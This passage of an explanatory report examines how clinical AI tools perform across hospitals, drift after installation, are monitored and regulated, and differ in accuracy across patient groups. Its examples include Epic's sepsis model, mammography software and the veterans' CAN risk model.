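| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This is a clear improvement over the old version, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% on the same patients. The new version also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

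The cut-offs in the table show that the same score meant different things at different hospitals, even after every site had trained the model on its own data. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory had used Michigan's 14, it would have had many more false alarms.

The table also shows that the prevalence formula isn't enough on its own to predict the positive predictive value at another hospital. If Oregon and MetroHealth differed only in how common sepsis is, the value would drop from 26% in Oregon to about 8% at MetroHealth. The actual value at MetroHealth was 20%, because the model raised far fewer false alarms among patients without sepsis there.

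Part of the reason is probably that those patients were easier to rule out. Half of MetroHealth's encounters lasted about five hours or less, so many must have been short emergency visits, and a patient with a sprained ankle is easy to score as low risk for sepsis. A hospital that reports 0.92 may just have more patients like this. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found the same effect within one health system. They tested the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a network of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, the group for whom doctors most need help.

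Wong and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias in their figures. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order cultures and give antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, and so help to create the diagnosis it predicted. The rate of sepsis at the four sites did not change when they began using the new model, which suggests that the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing clinicians the scores, and still got results as good as the AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported at its three development sites.

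The silent test left some doubt about leakage. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, though it did not fall when they used cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off point. The drop is hard to interpret because another measure of accuracy improved in the same analysis. The number of cases and the AUROC also depended on how sepsis was defined. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.85 under the CDC's definition (3,881 cases) and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's (2,366 cases).

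Even where the new model works best, it still has two weaknesses. First, it raises many false alarms. Unless the hospital silences repeat alerts, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Second, its scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The cut-off that caught 60% of the remaining cases therefore caught about 42% of the total. Many of the excluded patients were probably already getting treatment, so missing them may matter less than these figures suggest.

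More worryingly, many hospitals have not switched to the new version. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. If the old model had been an authorised device with a known defect, its maker might have had to announce a recall. Because it was not, each hospital had to notice the research and decide for itself.

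By then hospitals could also buy authorised alternatives. Prenosis, a Chicago company, won De Novo classification for its Sepsis ImmunoScore in 2024, based on a study of 750 people at three sites. A second product, from Bayesian Health, got 510(k) clearance on 30 April 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The FDA had reviewed the evidence for both, but the ImmunoScore study was too small to show much about how performance differs between hospitals. If a fifth of the people had sepsis, each site would have had about 50 cases, and if sensitivity measured 80% at one site, the true figure could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

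### Eye screening and X-rays

Sepsis may be an unfair test, since doctors disagree about what counts as a case. Diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes causes to the back of the eye, is easier to define, and a program can look for it in a photograph.

In a 2021 study in *Diabetes Care*, the ophthalmologist Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven retinopathy systems from five companies on 311,604 retinal images from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Most of the systems had no FDA authorisation, but clinics somewhere in the world were using them. Their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. One system found only 74% of the most advanced cases, significantly fewer than the people who normally graded the images. Another was about as good as those graders, and two were more sensitive. The researchers had invited 23 companies, and the 18 that did not take part may have been less confident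 in their products. The researchers also anonymised the results, so a clinic could not use them to choose a system.

A program can also fail at a new site without giving a wrong answer. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses in Thailand use a Google system that had matched specialists in earlier tests. Google was still studying the system there, and the FDA had not authorised it. Nurses often took the eye photographs in rooms they could not darken properly, and the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections delayed the grading of the rest.

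Google had designed the system to reject bad images instead of guessing, which is a sensible safeguard when the distribution of inputs changes. But under the study's rules, a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist, often on another day and some distance away, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in it. The problems were largely with lighting and logistics, and Google's later results in Thailand were much better.

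*Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease, Pneumothorax, and Pleural Effusion* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared four authorised products on X-rays of 2,040 patients from four Danish hospitals. For fluid around the lungs, the AUROCs were all between 0.94 and 0.97, but sensitivity ranged from 62% to 95%. The products ranked patients in nearly the same order, and the differences in sensitivity came mostly from where each company had set its cut-off. Epic's scores have the same problem, which is fairly easy to fix if the company lets a hospital change the cut-off.

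The other problem the Danish study found is harder to fix. The products' specificity for airspace disease, which includes pneumonia, was 85% to 96% on X-rays that were normal or showed a single abnormality, but 27% to 69% on X-rays with four or more. A hospital that treats sicker patients would therefore get many more false alarms from the same product, much as the nine-hospital study found for sepsis.

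Performance held up well in other tests. *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection and Bone Age Prediction* (Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024) tested seven lung nodule products on X-rays from Dutch hospitals that the companies had not seen. Four did better than the average human reader, and none did clearly worse. As in the veterans study, companies could decline to take part, and only nine of the 17 eligible products in the whole project were tested. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed an authorised program across twelve German screening sites, and radiologists found more cancers when they used it.

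Some narrow systems do work at new hospitals, but a buyer could not have told from a product's description whether it was one of them. The retinopathy systems with 51% and 86% sensitivity, for example, had the same purpose and the same kind of input.

### Should every hospital run its own test?

Epic's model has the same task in every hospital, but the right cut-off for it still ranged from 14 to 37. This is evidence against Relins and Birks's argument that findings about a narrow system carry over from one deployment to the next because the task stays the same. Epic's second version supports their other claim, that developers can measure and correct a narrow system's errors.

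Wong and colleagues therefore want each hospital to test the model on its own patients. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, 2023) recommends the same, having found that a score meant to identify patients who were getting worse had only modest accuracy.

The number of cases such a test needs depends on how precise the answer has to be. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level, the imaginary hospital would need roughly 140 patients with bleeds. Since 5% of its scans show bleeds, that means about 2,800 scans. With a margin of ten points, it would need only about 35 bleeds, or 700 scans. That would be enough to detect a failure as severe as the 51% retinopathy system's, but not a drop from 90% to 85%.

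Testing a sepsis model takes more cases, because a sensitivity near 60% is harder to estimate precisely. Estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 370 sepsis cases, which MetroHealth would see in about eleven weeks. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham network had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, so one of them working alone would need more than three years.

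Training the model locally is even harder for a hospital of that size. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 past encounters, and one of its smallest hospitals would take about twenty years to collect that many. Epic may well accept fewer. Small hospitals can also pool their records, but only if they belong to a large network or can find other hospitals willing to share. The two small hospitals at Mass General Brigham used the version trained on the whole network's patients, and its AUROC at those hospitals was 0.89, the same as for the network overall.

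Testing a model at a new hospital mainly takes skilled people's time. Dutta and colleagues had to match the model's inputs to their own records, write database queries to work out who had sepsis by each definition, and check a sample of 35 patients' records by hand. The team included emergency doctors, infectious disease specialists and data staff. The work may be simpler for a program that reads scans, since a radiologist has already reported on every scan and the hospital can compare the program's answers with those reports. The hospital would still need to review the disagreements, because the radiologist will sometimes be wrong.

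A silent test puts no patient at risk, but it delays the benefits of a good program and isn't always practical. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, but they couldn't because the hospitals already depended on the old one for patient care.

Many hospitals do not test predictive models on their own data. In *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to do so. Local testing therefore gives patients the least protection at the hospitals least able to cope with a bad program. Researchers also seldom study those hospitals, and all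 four health systems in the 2026 validation had staff who could run such a test.

It also seems wasteful for thousands of hospitals to repeat the same work. Makers could do much of it by testing a product at a wide range of hospitals before sale and publishing each hospital's results, so that a small rural hospital could look up others like itself. It would then need only a brief local check, mainly to set the cut-off and rule out a gross failure. Few makers publish such results now, and the FDA does not require it. Until they do, a hospital that installs a program without testing it first is in effect testing it on its own patients, usually without recording the results.

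## Does a model keep working after it is installed?

A program can pass a hospital's own test and still fail there a few years later. Most medical AI programs have fixed weights (the internal numbers set during training), so they will give the same scan the same score in ten years. But the hospital changes. Dataset shift that develops over time at one place is called drift.

Many changes in a hospital can make an installed model less accurate. A new disease may arrive, or the local population may get older. With a better treatment, a test result that used to predict death may no longer do so. New billing codes can make an illness suddenly seem rarer. A new scanner may produce smoother images than the old one. An update to the records system may rename a blood test, so that the model receives a blank where it used to receive a number.

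### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

The first Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used without FDA authorisation, met a new disease in early 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts in four health systems before and after each one's first COVID-19 case:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital each day | 10,159 | 6,634 |
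| Alerts each day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. But losing those patients could not have added 410 alerts a day. Two weeks later the daily count had reached 1,504.

The study did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were right. Many people with COVID-19 were dangerously ill, and flagging them may have been correct. Even so, the alerts triggered routines that hospitals had designed mainly for bacterial sepsis, at a time when staff had little attention to spare. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the university turned off the alerts within about four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

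### A software update on a mammography machine

A program's performance can also drift because of a change that people barely notice. Mia, a device authorised in Europe, gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1 for cancer risk. Researchers ran it on stored mammograms from 55,916 women screened in north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. At the maker's standard cut-off, Mia would have flagged 48% of the women for recall, compared with the 5% whom the screening service recalled. Its AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked the women very well by risk, but the cut-off was wrong for these mammography machines.

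The maker then set a new cut-off using a sample of the local mammograms, which exposed a second problem. Four of the five mammography machines had received a software upgrade at different times. After the upgrades, the share of women Mia would have called back rose about threefold, from 8–13% a month to 24–39%, although Mia itself had not changed. The radiologists who read the same images called back about as many women as before, so their results showed no sign of the problem.

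Separate cut-offs for the old and new machine software largely solved the problem. Mia would then have called back 13% of the women and found 91% of the cancers that screening had detected. The first human reader called back 5% and found 86%.

The test used past mammograms and affected nobody's care, and the 48% call-back rate came from the maker's original cut-off. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), a Royal College of Radiologists guide for British hospitals, wrongly describes the test as an event in a working clinic and attributes a call-back rate of nearly 50% to the upgrade. The guide's advice to check a program after every change to a scanner is still sound.

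More recent studies suggest that the Scottish case was not isolated. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports on a Google system that had done well on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, on 9,266 cases and without letting it influence care, the data had shifted so much that they had to reset the cut-off. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) points out that most studies test a program at one site on one manufacturer's machine. A hospital cannot predict from such a study what will happen when it replaces its machine.

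In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) compared settings on machines across the United Kingdom to find potential problems before they occurred. They used images of a test object that hospitals already take for quality control. This method is an inexpensive way to find machines whose images might cause a program to make errors, but it cannot show whether they do.

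All of these studies of screening products examine sudden shifts or differences between machines. Studies that follow one authorised product through years of ordinary use seem to be very rare, and some of the best long-term evidence comes from a tool that is not on the FDA's list.

### The veterans' risk model

The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans, uses a model called CAN to estimate each patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated its scores for more than five million veterans a year. They counted the top 10% of scores as high risk, as several of the agency's programmes do.

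| Scores from December | Veterans who died or went into hospital | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% |

By 2020 the model was producing about 18,300 more false positives than in 2016, although its AUROC and overall accuracy had stayed stable and its sensitivity was still about 48%. A hospital that tracked only those three measures would have missed the increase.

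The cut-off explains most of the drop in positive predictive value. CAN ranks veterans against one another, so it always labels a tenth of them "high risk", however healthy the group is. If only 3 in 100 fall ill, at least 7 of the 10 people flagged must be false positives, even with a perfect model. With sensitivity unchanged, the lower rate of illness alone would have cut the positive predictive value from 18.3% to about 14.4%, nearly the whole drop. The model still ranked people about as well, but those it flagged were less likely to fall ill.

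Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the pandemic, and they found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. But the timing doesn't fit perfectly, because more than half of the fall came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019, and the outcomes for the later group ran only to March 2020, when the pandemic was just reaching American hospitals. Something else may have contributed, such as a change in how hospitals admitted patients or recorded admissions.

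The agency also used the high-risk group to check whether very ill veterans were getting palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms. Among high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who neither died nor went into hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69% in two years. These veterans may well have needed the visit anyway, but managers who used this group to judge the service were looking at a different mix of patients each year.

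### Does every model drift?

Some models stay accurate for years. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for sepsis, delirium and sudden kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals, then tested them on records up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly from year to year for any of the six models, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. The sepsis and delirium models became less well calibrated, meaning that their predicted risks matched the actual rates of these conditions less closely, but the researchers calculated that this did not affect the models' usefulness for decisions.

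The team included staff of Dedalus, which sells hospital software, and tested the models on past records rather than in use. It had removed inputs that reveal a doctor's suspicion, such as tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients. This may have helped the models keep working, because doctors' habits can change quickly in a crisis.

Three studies of kidney-injury prediction show that a hospital can't tell from a model's task how quickly the model will go out of date. The German models held steady, with an AUROC of about 0.90 in both 2020 and 2021. *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which drift cut a research model's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.70, while models that predicted readmission to intensive care lost only 0.01 to 0.03. Xu, Li and colleagues studied kidney-injury prediction over a long period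 and found that drift was uneven. Updating the model could improve its performance, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin.

The lightest way to update a model is recalibration, which adjusts the scores without changing the model's inner workings. The heaviest is to refit the whole model on new data. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (2022) warns that a full refit can make the model worse if the new data are scarce, since the model may fit chance patterns in the small sample and lose what it learned from the old data. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. Ordinary recalibration would not change which patients CAN flags, because the flags depend only on how patients are ranked, and recalibration keeps the ranking the same.

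### When a correct warning looks false

Updating has a further difficulty, which is that a model in use changes the data that people later judge it by. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients on a ward may soon need intensive care. Without extra treatment, 40 of them would. So would 10 patients it did not flag. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent half of the 40 emergencies:

| | Without extra treatment | What the records show |
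|---|---|---|
| Emergencies among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Emergencies among the others | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model seems to have got worse because its warnings worked. If it were retrained on these records, the new version would learn that patients like the 20 who avoided intensive care are at low risk, and might stop warning about them. Future patients like these would then miss the early treatment that kept those 20 safe.

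The problem mainly affects models that predict something doctors can prevent. It would hardly affect the imaginary head-scan program, because a bleed already on a scan stays there whatever the doctor does next. Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as when a sepsis alert prompts the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis.

The published figures are evidence against feedback as the cause in the veterans' case. Feedback is an obvious possible explanation there too, because the version of CAN that Kolla and colleagues studied went into use in January 2019, shortly before the largest drop. But if staff had prevented emergencies by acting on its scores, the improvement should have been greatest among the veterans it flagged. Between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, deaths and hospital stays fell by about 15% among flagged veterans and about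 24% among the rest.

A hospital can avoid the problem by testing a model before showing its warnings to staff. Once the model is in use, the cleanest test would be to hide some warnings at random, but few doctors would accept this if they believed the warnings saved lives. Recording what staff did after each warning is more practical, and would at least let analysts separate the patients who got extra treatment from those who didn't.

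### Why is drift hard to detect?

A hospital often learns late whether the program was right. A woman whose cancer it missed may find out only when she develops a lump, or at her next routine screening, which in Britain is three years later. The Google study followed women for 39 months to catch such cases. By then, the program and the mammography machine's software may both have changed. In some cases the hospital never learns, because the patient moves away or nobody investigates.

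Changes in a model's inputs are a poor guide to changes in its accuracy, although a hospital can see them immediately. Kolla and colleagues found that 19 of CAN's inputs had shifted markedly, including clinic visits, telephone consultations and blood results. When they rebuilt the model without those inputs, its performance drifted just as much. An alarm on the 19 inputs would have gone off in the right year, but engineers who responded by fixing them would not have fixed the drift.

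Drift is hard to detect when there are few cases, even if every diagnosis arrives on time. Suppose a hospital checks the head-scan program in batches of 1,000 scans, each with 50 bleeds, of which the program normally misses five. Chance alone will produce ten or more misses in about one batch in 40, so ten seems a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If a new scanner doubles the true miss rate, a single batch will contain ten or more misses only about 56% of the time. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would take ten times as long to collect each batch.

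People also notice some kinds of drift more than others. The Michigan nurses complained because they were getting too many alerts. If the model had started to miss patients instead, the nurses would have had fewer interruptions and probably wouldn't have complained.

### One way to monitor a program

The Royal College of Radiologists' guide describes an audit for a program that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. A hospital could carry it out as follows:

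1. Record the product, its software version and the date of installation. British rules have required such an inventory since October 2024 for software that helps to interpret X-rays and similar images.
2. Run the program in "shadow mode", in which it analyses every X-ray but doctors do not see its answers.
3. Compare each answer with the radiologist's report. Software can search the reports for mentions of a collapsed lung, leaving out phrases such as "no collapsed lung".
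4. Ask an expert to look again at every X-ray on which the program and the report disagree.
5. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, along with the share of all confirmed cases that the program caught and the radiologist missed.
6. Switch the program on, repeat the audit at regular intervals and investigate if the results change.

In the guide's example, the program and radiologists disagree on 3% of cases in one audit and 8% in the next. The hospital would then review the disagreements and watch the program more closely until it found the cause. If each audit covered 100 cases, the rise from three disagreements to eight could easily be luck, but if each covered 500, the rise from 15 to 40 almost certainly would not be.

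The method is practical, but it can't catch errors that the program and the radiologist share. If both miss a collapsed lung, they agree, and nobody looks again. The audit therefore overstates sensitivity unless the hospital also checks what later happened to patients. Disagreement may also fall after the program is switched on simply because radiologists can see its answers and go along with them.

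A hospital can detect a sudden fault more quickly by tracking the share of scans the program flags each week on each scanner, without waiting for any diagnosis. This check would have exposed the jump in the Scottish data within weeks. It cannot distinguish a fault from a wave of sicker patients, as the sepsis alerts of 2020 show, but a rise gives staff a reason to investigate.

### Updates that regulators approve in advance

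Software updates can change a program's answers as much as a new scanner can. Li and colleagues found that 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had received software updates, so for nearly half of these products, a hospital may be running a different version from the one in the original studies. The figure doesn't show how many updates altered the trained model, and some probably only fixed security holes or changed the display.

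The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit that ran the same scans through the old and new versions of a tool for measuring lung nodules (small spots on the lung). The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. The audit did not establish which version was right, and the new one may have been better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) mentions an earlier comparison of two successive versions of a mammography program, in which the newer one had higher sensitivity than human readers. Even a real improvement can mislead a doctor who compares this year's measurement with last year's, because a nodule may seem to have grown when only the software has changed.

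In the United States, a maker usually needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This protects patients from careless updates, but it gives makers a reason to put off retraining a model that has drifted. In 2022 Congress approved a compromise, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits with its application a plan that describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without another application.

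The maker of the head-scan program, for example, might plan to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. The plan could require a test on 500 new scans with bleeds and forbid the release of any version that performed below an agreed minimum. The maker could not use the plan to extend the program to a new purpose. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026) notes that updates outside an authorised plan, and retraining by a hospital, may need new validation.

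A plan of this kind is probably the best available answer to drift, because it lets the maker repair a model quickly and commits the maker to a test before anyone knows the result. But if each update may lower sensitivity by two percentage points, five updates could take it from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule, so the limit should be measured from the original version. The FDA approves the test in advance and doesn't normally review each result before release, so hospitals still need to run their own checks.

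The FDA has refused to let monitoring replace its review. In April 2026, it turned down the petition to exempt some radiology software and rejected relying on makers' own plans for monitoring after sale, citing the limits of such monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It said it would keep exploring change control plans.

### Who is watching?

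On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect and manage drift. Newberger (2025) wrote in *Request for Comments* that the agency's main concern seemed to be whether devices stay safe and effective throughout their lives. The deadline for answers was 1 December 2025. A year later, the FDA did not appear to have issued any guidance based on them. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA (2026) again asked for views on monitoring after sale.

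Hospitals have been left to do much of the monitoring, and many of their staff don't know the rules. In a European Society of Radiology survey, only 29% of respondents who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with European device law and its requirements for monitoring after sale, according to *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (2025).

The United States may get a shared monitoring system. In November 2026 ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help design the project. In the meantime, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to decide how they will detect a failure and who has the authority to take a device offline.

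## Does it work equally well for all groups of patients?

A program can work well on average but badly for one group of patients. Suppose the patients with a bleed fall into two groups, one with nine-tenths of them and the other with the remaining tenth, and the imaginary head-scan program finds 92% of bleeds in the larger group and 70% in the smaller. Its overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 70% = 89.8%, close to the 90% its maker advertises, yet it misses 30% of bleeds in the smaller group, compared with 8% in the larger.

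The gap could be much wider without showing up in the average. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case, in which every missed patient belongs to the same group:

Lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ the group's share of cases

Their example is Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program for chest X-rays, whose sensitivity averaged 84% across published studies. Women made up 47% of the patients, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66% with the same average. Asian patients typically made up 14%, and sensitivity for them could be zero. The average alone cannot rule out a gap that large, though nobody expects one.

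Small tests can't rule out worse performance in a smaller group either. If a test includes 50 people with bleeds, only about five will come from the smaller group. A program with 70% sensitivity in that group would still find at least four of the five more than half the time, and so would appear to work well. Walston and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of patients had tuberculosis, a study would need about 1,400 patients of each sex to measure a program's sensitivity well in both. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they checked, 14 may have been too small.

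### How gaps arise

A program can be accurate at the wrong task. Many American health systems routinely used a commercial algorithm, which was not an authorised device, to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its developers had treated as a measure of need. But the health system spends less on Black patients, who have less access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore ranks a patient who struggles to see a doctor below an equally ill patient who does not.

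Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one academic centre. But the algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Changing the algorithm's target to a combination of health and cost removed 84% of the bias.

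Relins and Birks argue that developers can find out whom a narrow system fails by breaking down its error rate, but this only works if the labels measure the right thing. In this case, an audit that compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong.

Biased measurements can cause similar trouble. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. An AI program that relies on oximeter readings will be affected by this error.

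Even with a sensible target, a program may make more mistakes for some groups than for others. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained research models on large public collections of X-rays. The models labelled sick patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or Hispanic, under 20, or on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes. This error was often even more common among patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

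In a 2022 reply, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker questioned how much of this pattern came from the models. They wrote that the groups also differed in how common disease was, and possibly in how accurate the labels were, and that either difference could produce such a pattern. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so nobody had checked most of them against a firm diagnosis.

The gap doesn't always favor the same group. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a research model on one of the same public collections to spot enlarged hearts. Its sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 43% for White patients, though it also raised more false alarms among Black patients. Sensitivity varied almost as much with the direction of the X-ray beam. It was 59% when the beam passed from back to front,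 the usual method for judging heart size, and 46% when it passed from front to back, which makes the heart look bigger.

Bissoto and colleagues then had software sort the X-rays into 15 groups without using any recorded patient details. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, far more than it varied by sex, age or race. Part of this spread is an artefact, because the sorting used the model's own predictions, and a group of high-scoring patients is bound to have high sensitivity and many false alarms. Still, some groups shared a recognisable feature, such as a pacemaker, that an audit by sex and race would have missed.

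A third cause is a shortage of training examples. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested three programs on 656 photographs of skin conditions confirmed by biopsy. Two were research models and the third was available online. All three did worse than in their original tests, particularly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Further training on some of the new photographs closed the gap in performance between light and dark skin, which suggests that a lack of such examples had caused much of it.

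### Can a maker close the gap before sale?

The skin photographs all came from Stanford, so the repair might not have worked elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained research models on X-rays, skin photographs and eye images, and confirmed that the models used signs of a patient's race, sex or age as shortcuts. Standard corrections reduced the gaps between groups on data from the original source, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere.

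For example, suppose that one hospital X-rays most of its Black patients on an old machine that lowers the program's scores. The program's maker sets a lower cut-off for Black patients, and the program then misses the same share of disease in every group. At a second hospital, which uses one machine for all patients, the lower cut-off causes extra false alarms for Black patients, and the program misses a larger share of disease in other patients than in Black patients.

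A maker that corrects a model at one site therefore cannot promise that it will work equally well for all groups at other sites. Yang and colleagues found that the models that encoded the least information about patients' demographics tended to be fairer at new sites. A maker could choose among candidate models on that basis, but hospitals would still need to check whether the chosen model is fair to their own patients.

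For small groups, that check takes a lot of patients. The imaginary hospital needed about 2,800 scans to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. It would need about 28,000 scans to measure it as precisely for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients.

### What makers disclose

Buyers will usually not find results broken down by patient group. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* checked the FDA's public summaries of 691 devices authorised by July 2023 for such results. The newest audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on fairness, which meant either results by group or steps to reduce bias. Walston and colleagues searched the scientific literature instead and found 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products.

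| Audit | Documents | With evidence by group | By race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 FDA summaries | 60 (9%) | 17 (2%) |
| Salih and colleagues | 1,105 FDA summaries | 130 (12%) | Not counted separately |
| Walston and colleagues | 545 published studies | 77 (14%) | 8 (1%) |

Salih and colleagues report their figure as 25% because they left out 586 summaries in which they found nothing relevant to trustworthy AI. Including them gives 12%, which may be somewhat too low because the screening relied on words such as "fairness" and "bias", and a summary can give separate results for men and women without using either.

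The FDA summaries are improving. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found results by group for 2.5% of devices authorised before 2021 and 19% of later ones. Among the summaries that Salih and colleagues included, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 13% in 2021 to 34% in 2025. Walston and colleagues found no clear improvement in published studies, and manufacturer-sponsored studies were no better or worse than the rest.

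More summaries describe the people in the test, which is useful but doesn't show how well the device worked for them. Of the summaries for the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 43.5% gave patients' sex and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity, according to Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

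Registered trials are a little better at reporting results by group. Of the 34 that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 27% reported any analysis by group and three reported race or ethnicity, according to the medical information service epocrates. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product in Japan whose documents gave results by age, sex or ethnicity.

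Lui and Wang (2026) point out in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that a public summary without results by patient group does not prove the review was careless, because FDA reviewers may have examined such results without making them public.

### Children

Children are an especially clear case because their bodies look different from adults' on scans. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) found 149 devices whose authorisation covered children. Only 28 of the devices' summaries showed that the maker had included children in its tests. Another 22 described tests on adults alone, and 99 did not make clear whether any children took part.

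In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) counted 42 devices labelled for specific ages under 18. Another 102 had general labels such as "all ages". Brewster and colleagues probably counted most of those, so the two figures are compatible. None of the 102 had a registered trial listed that could show whether the maker had tested the device on children.

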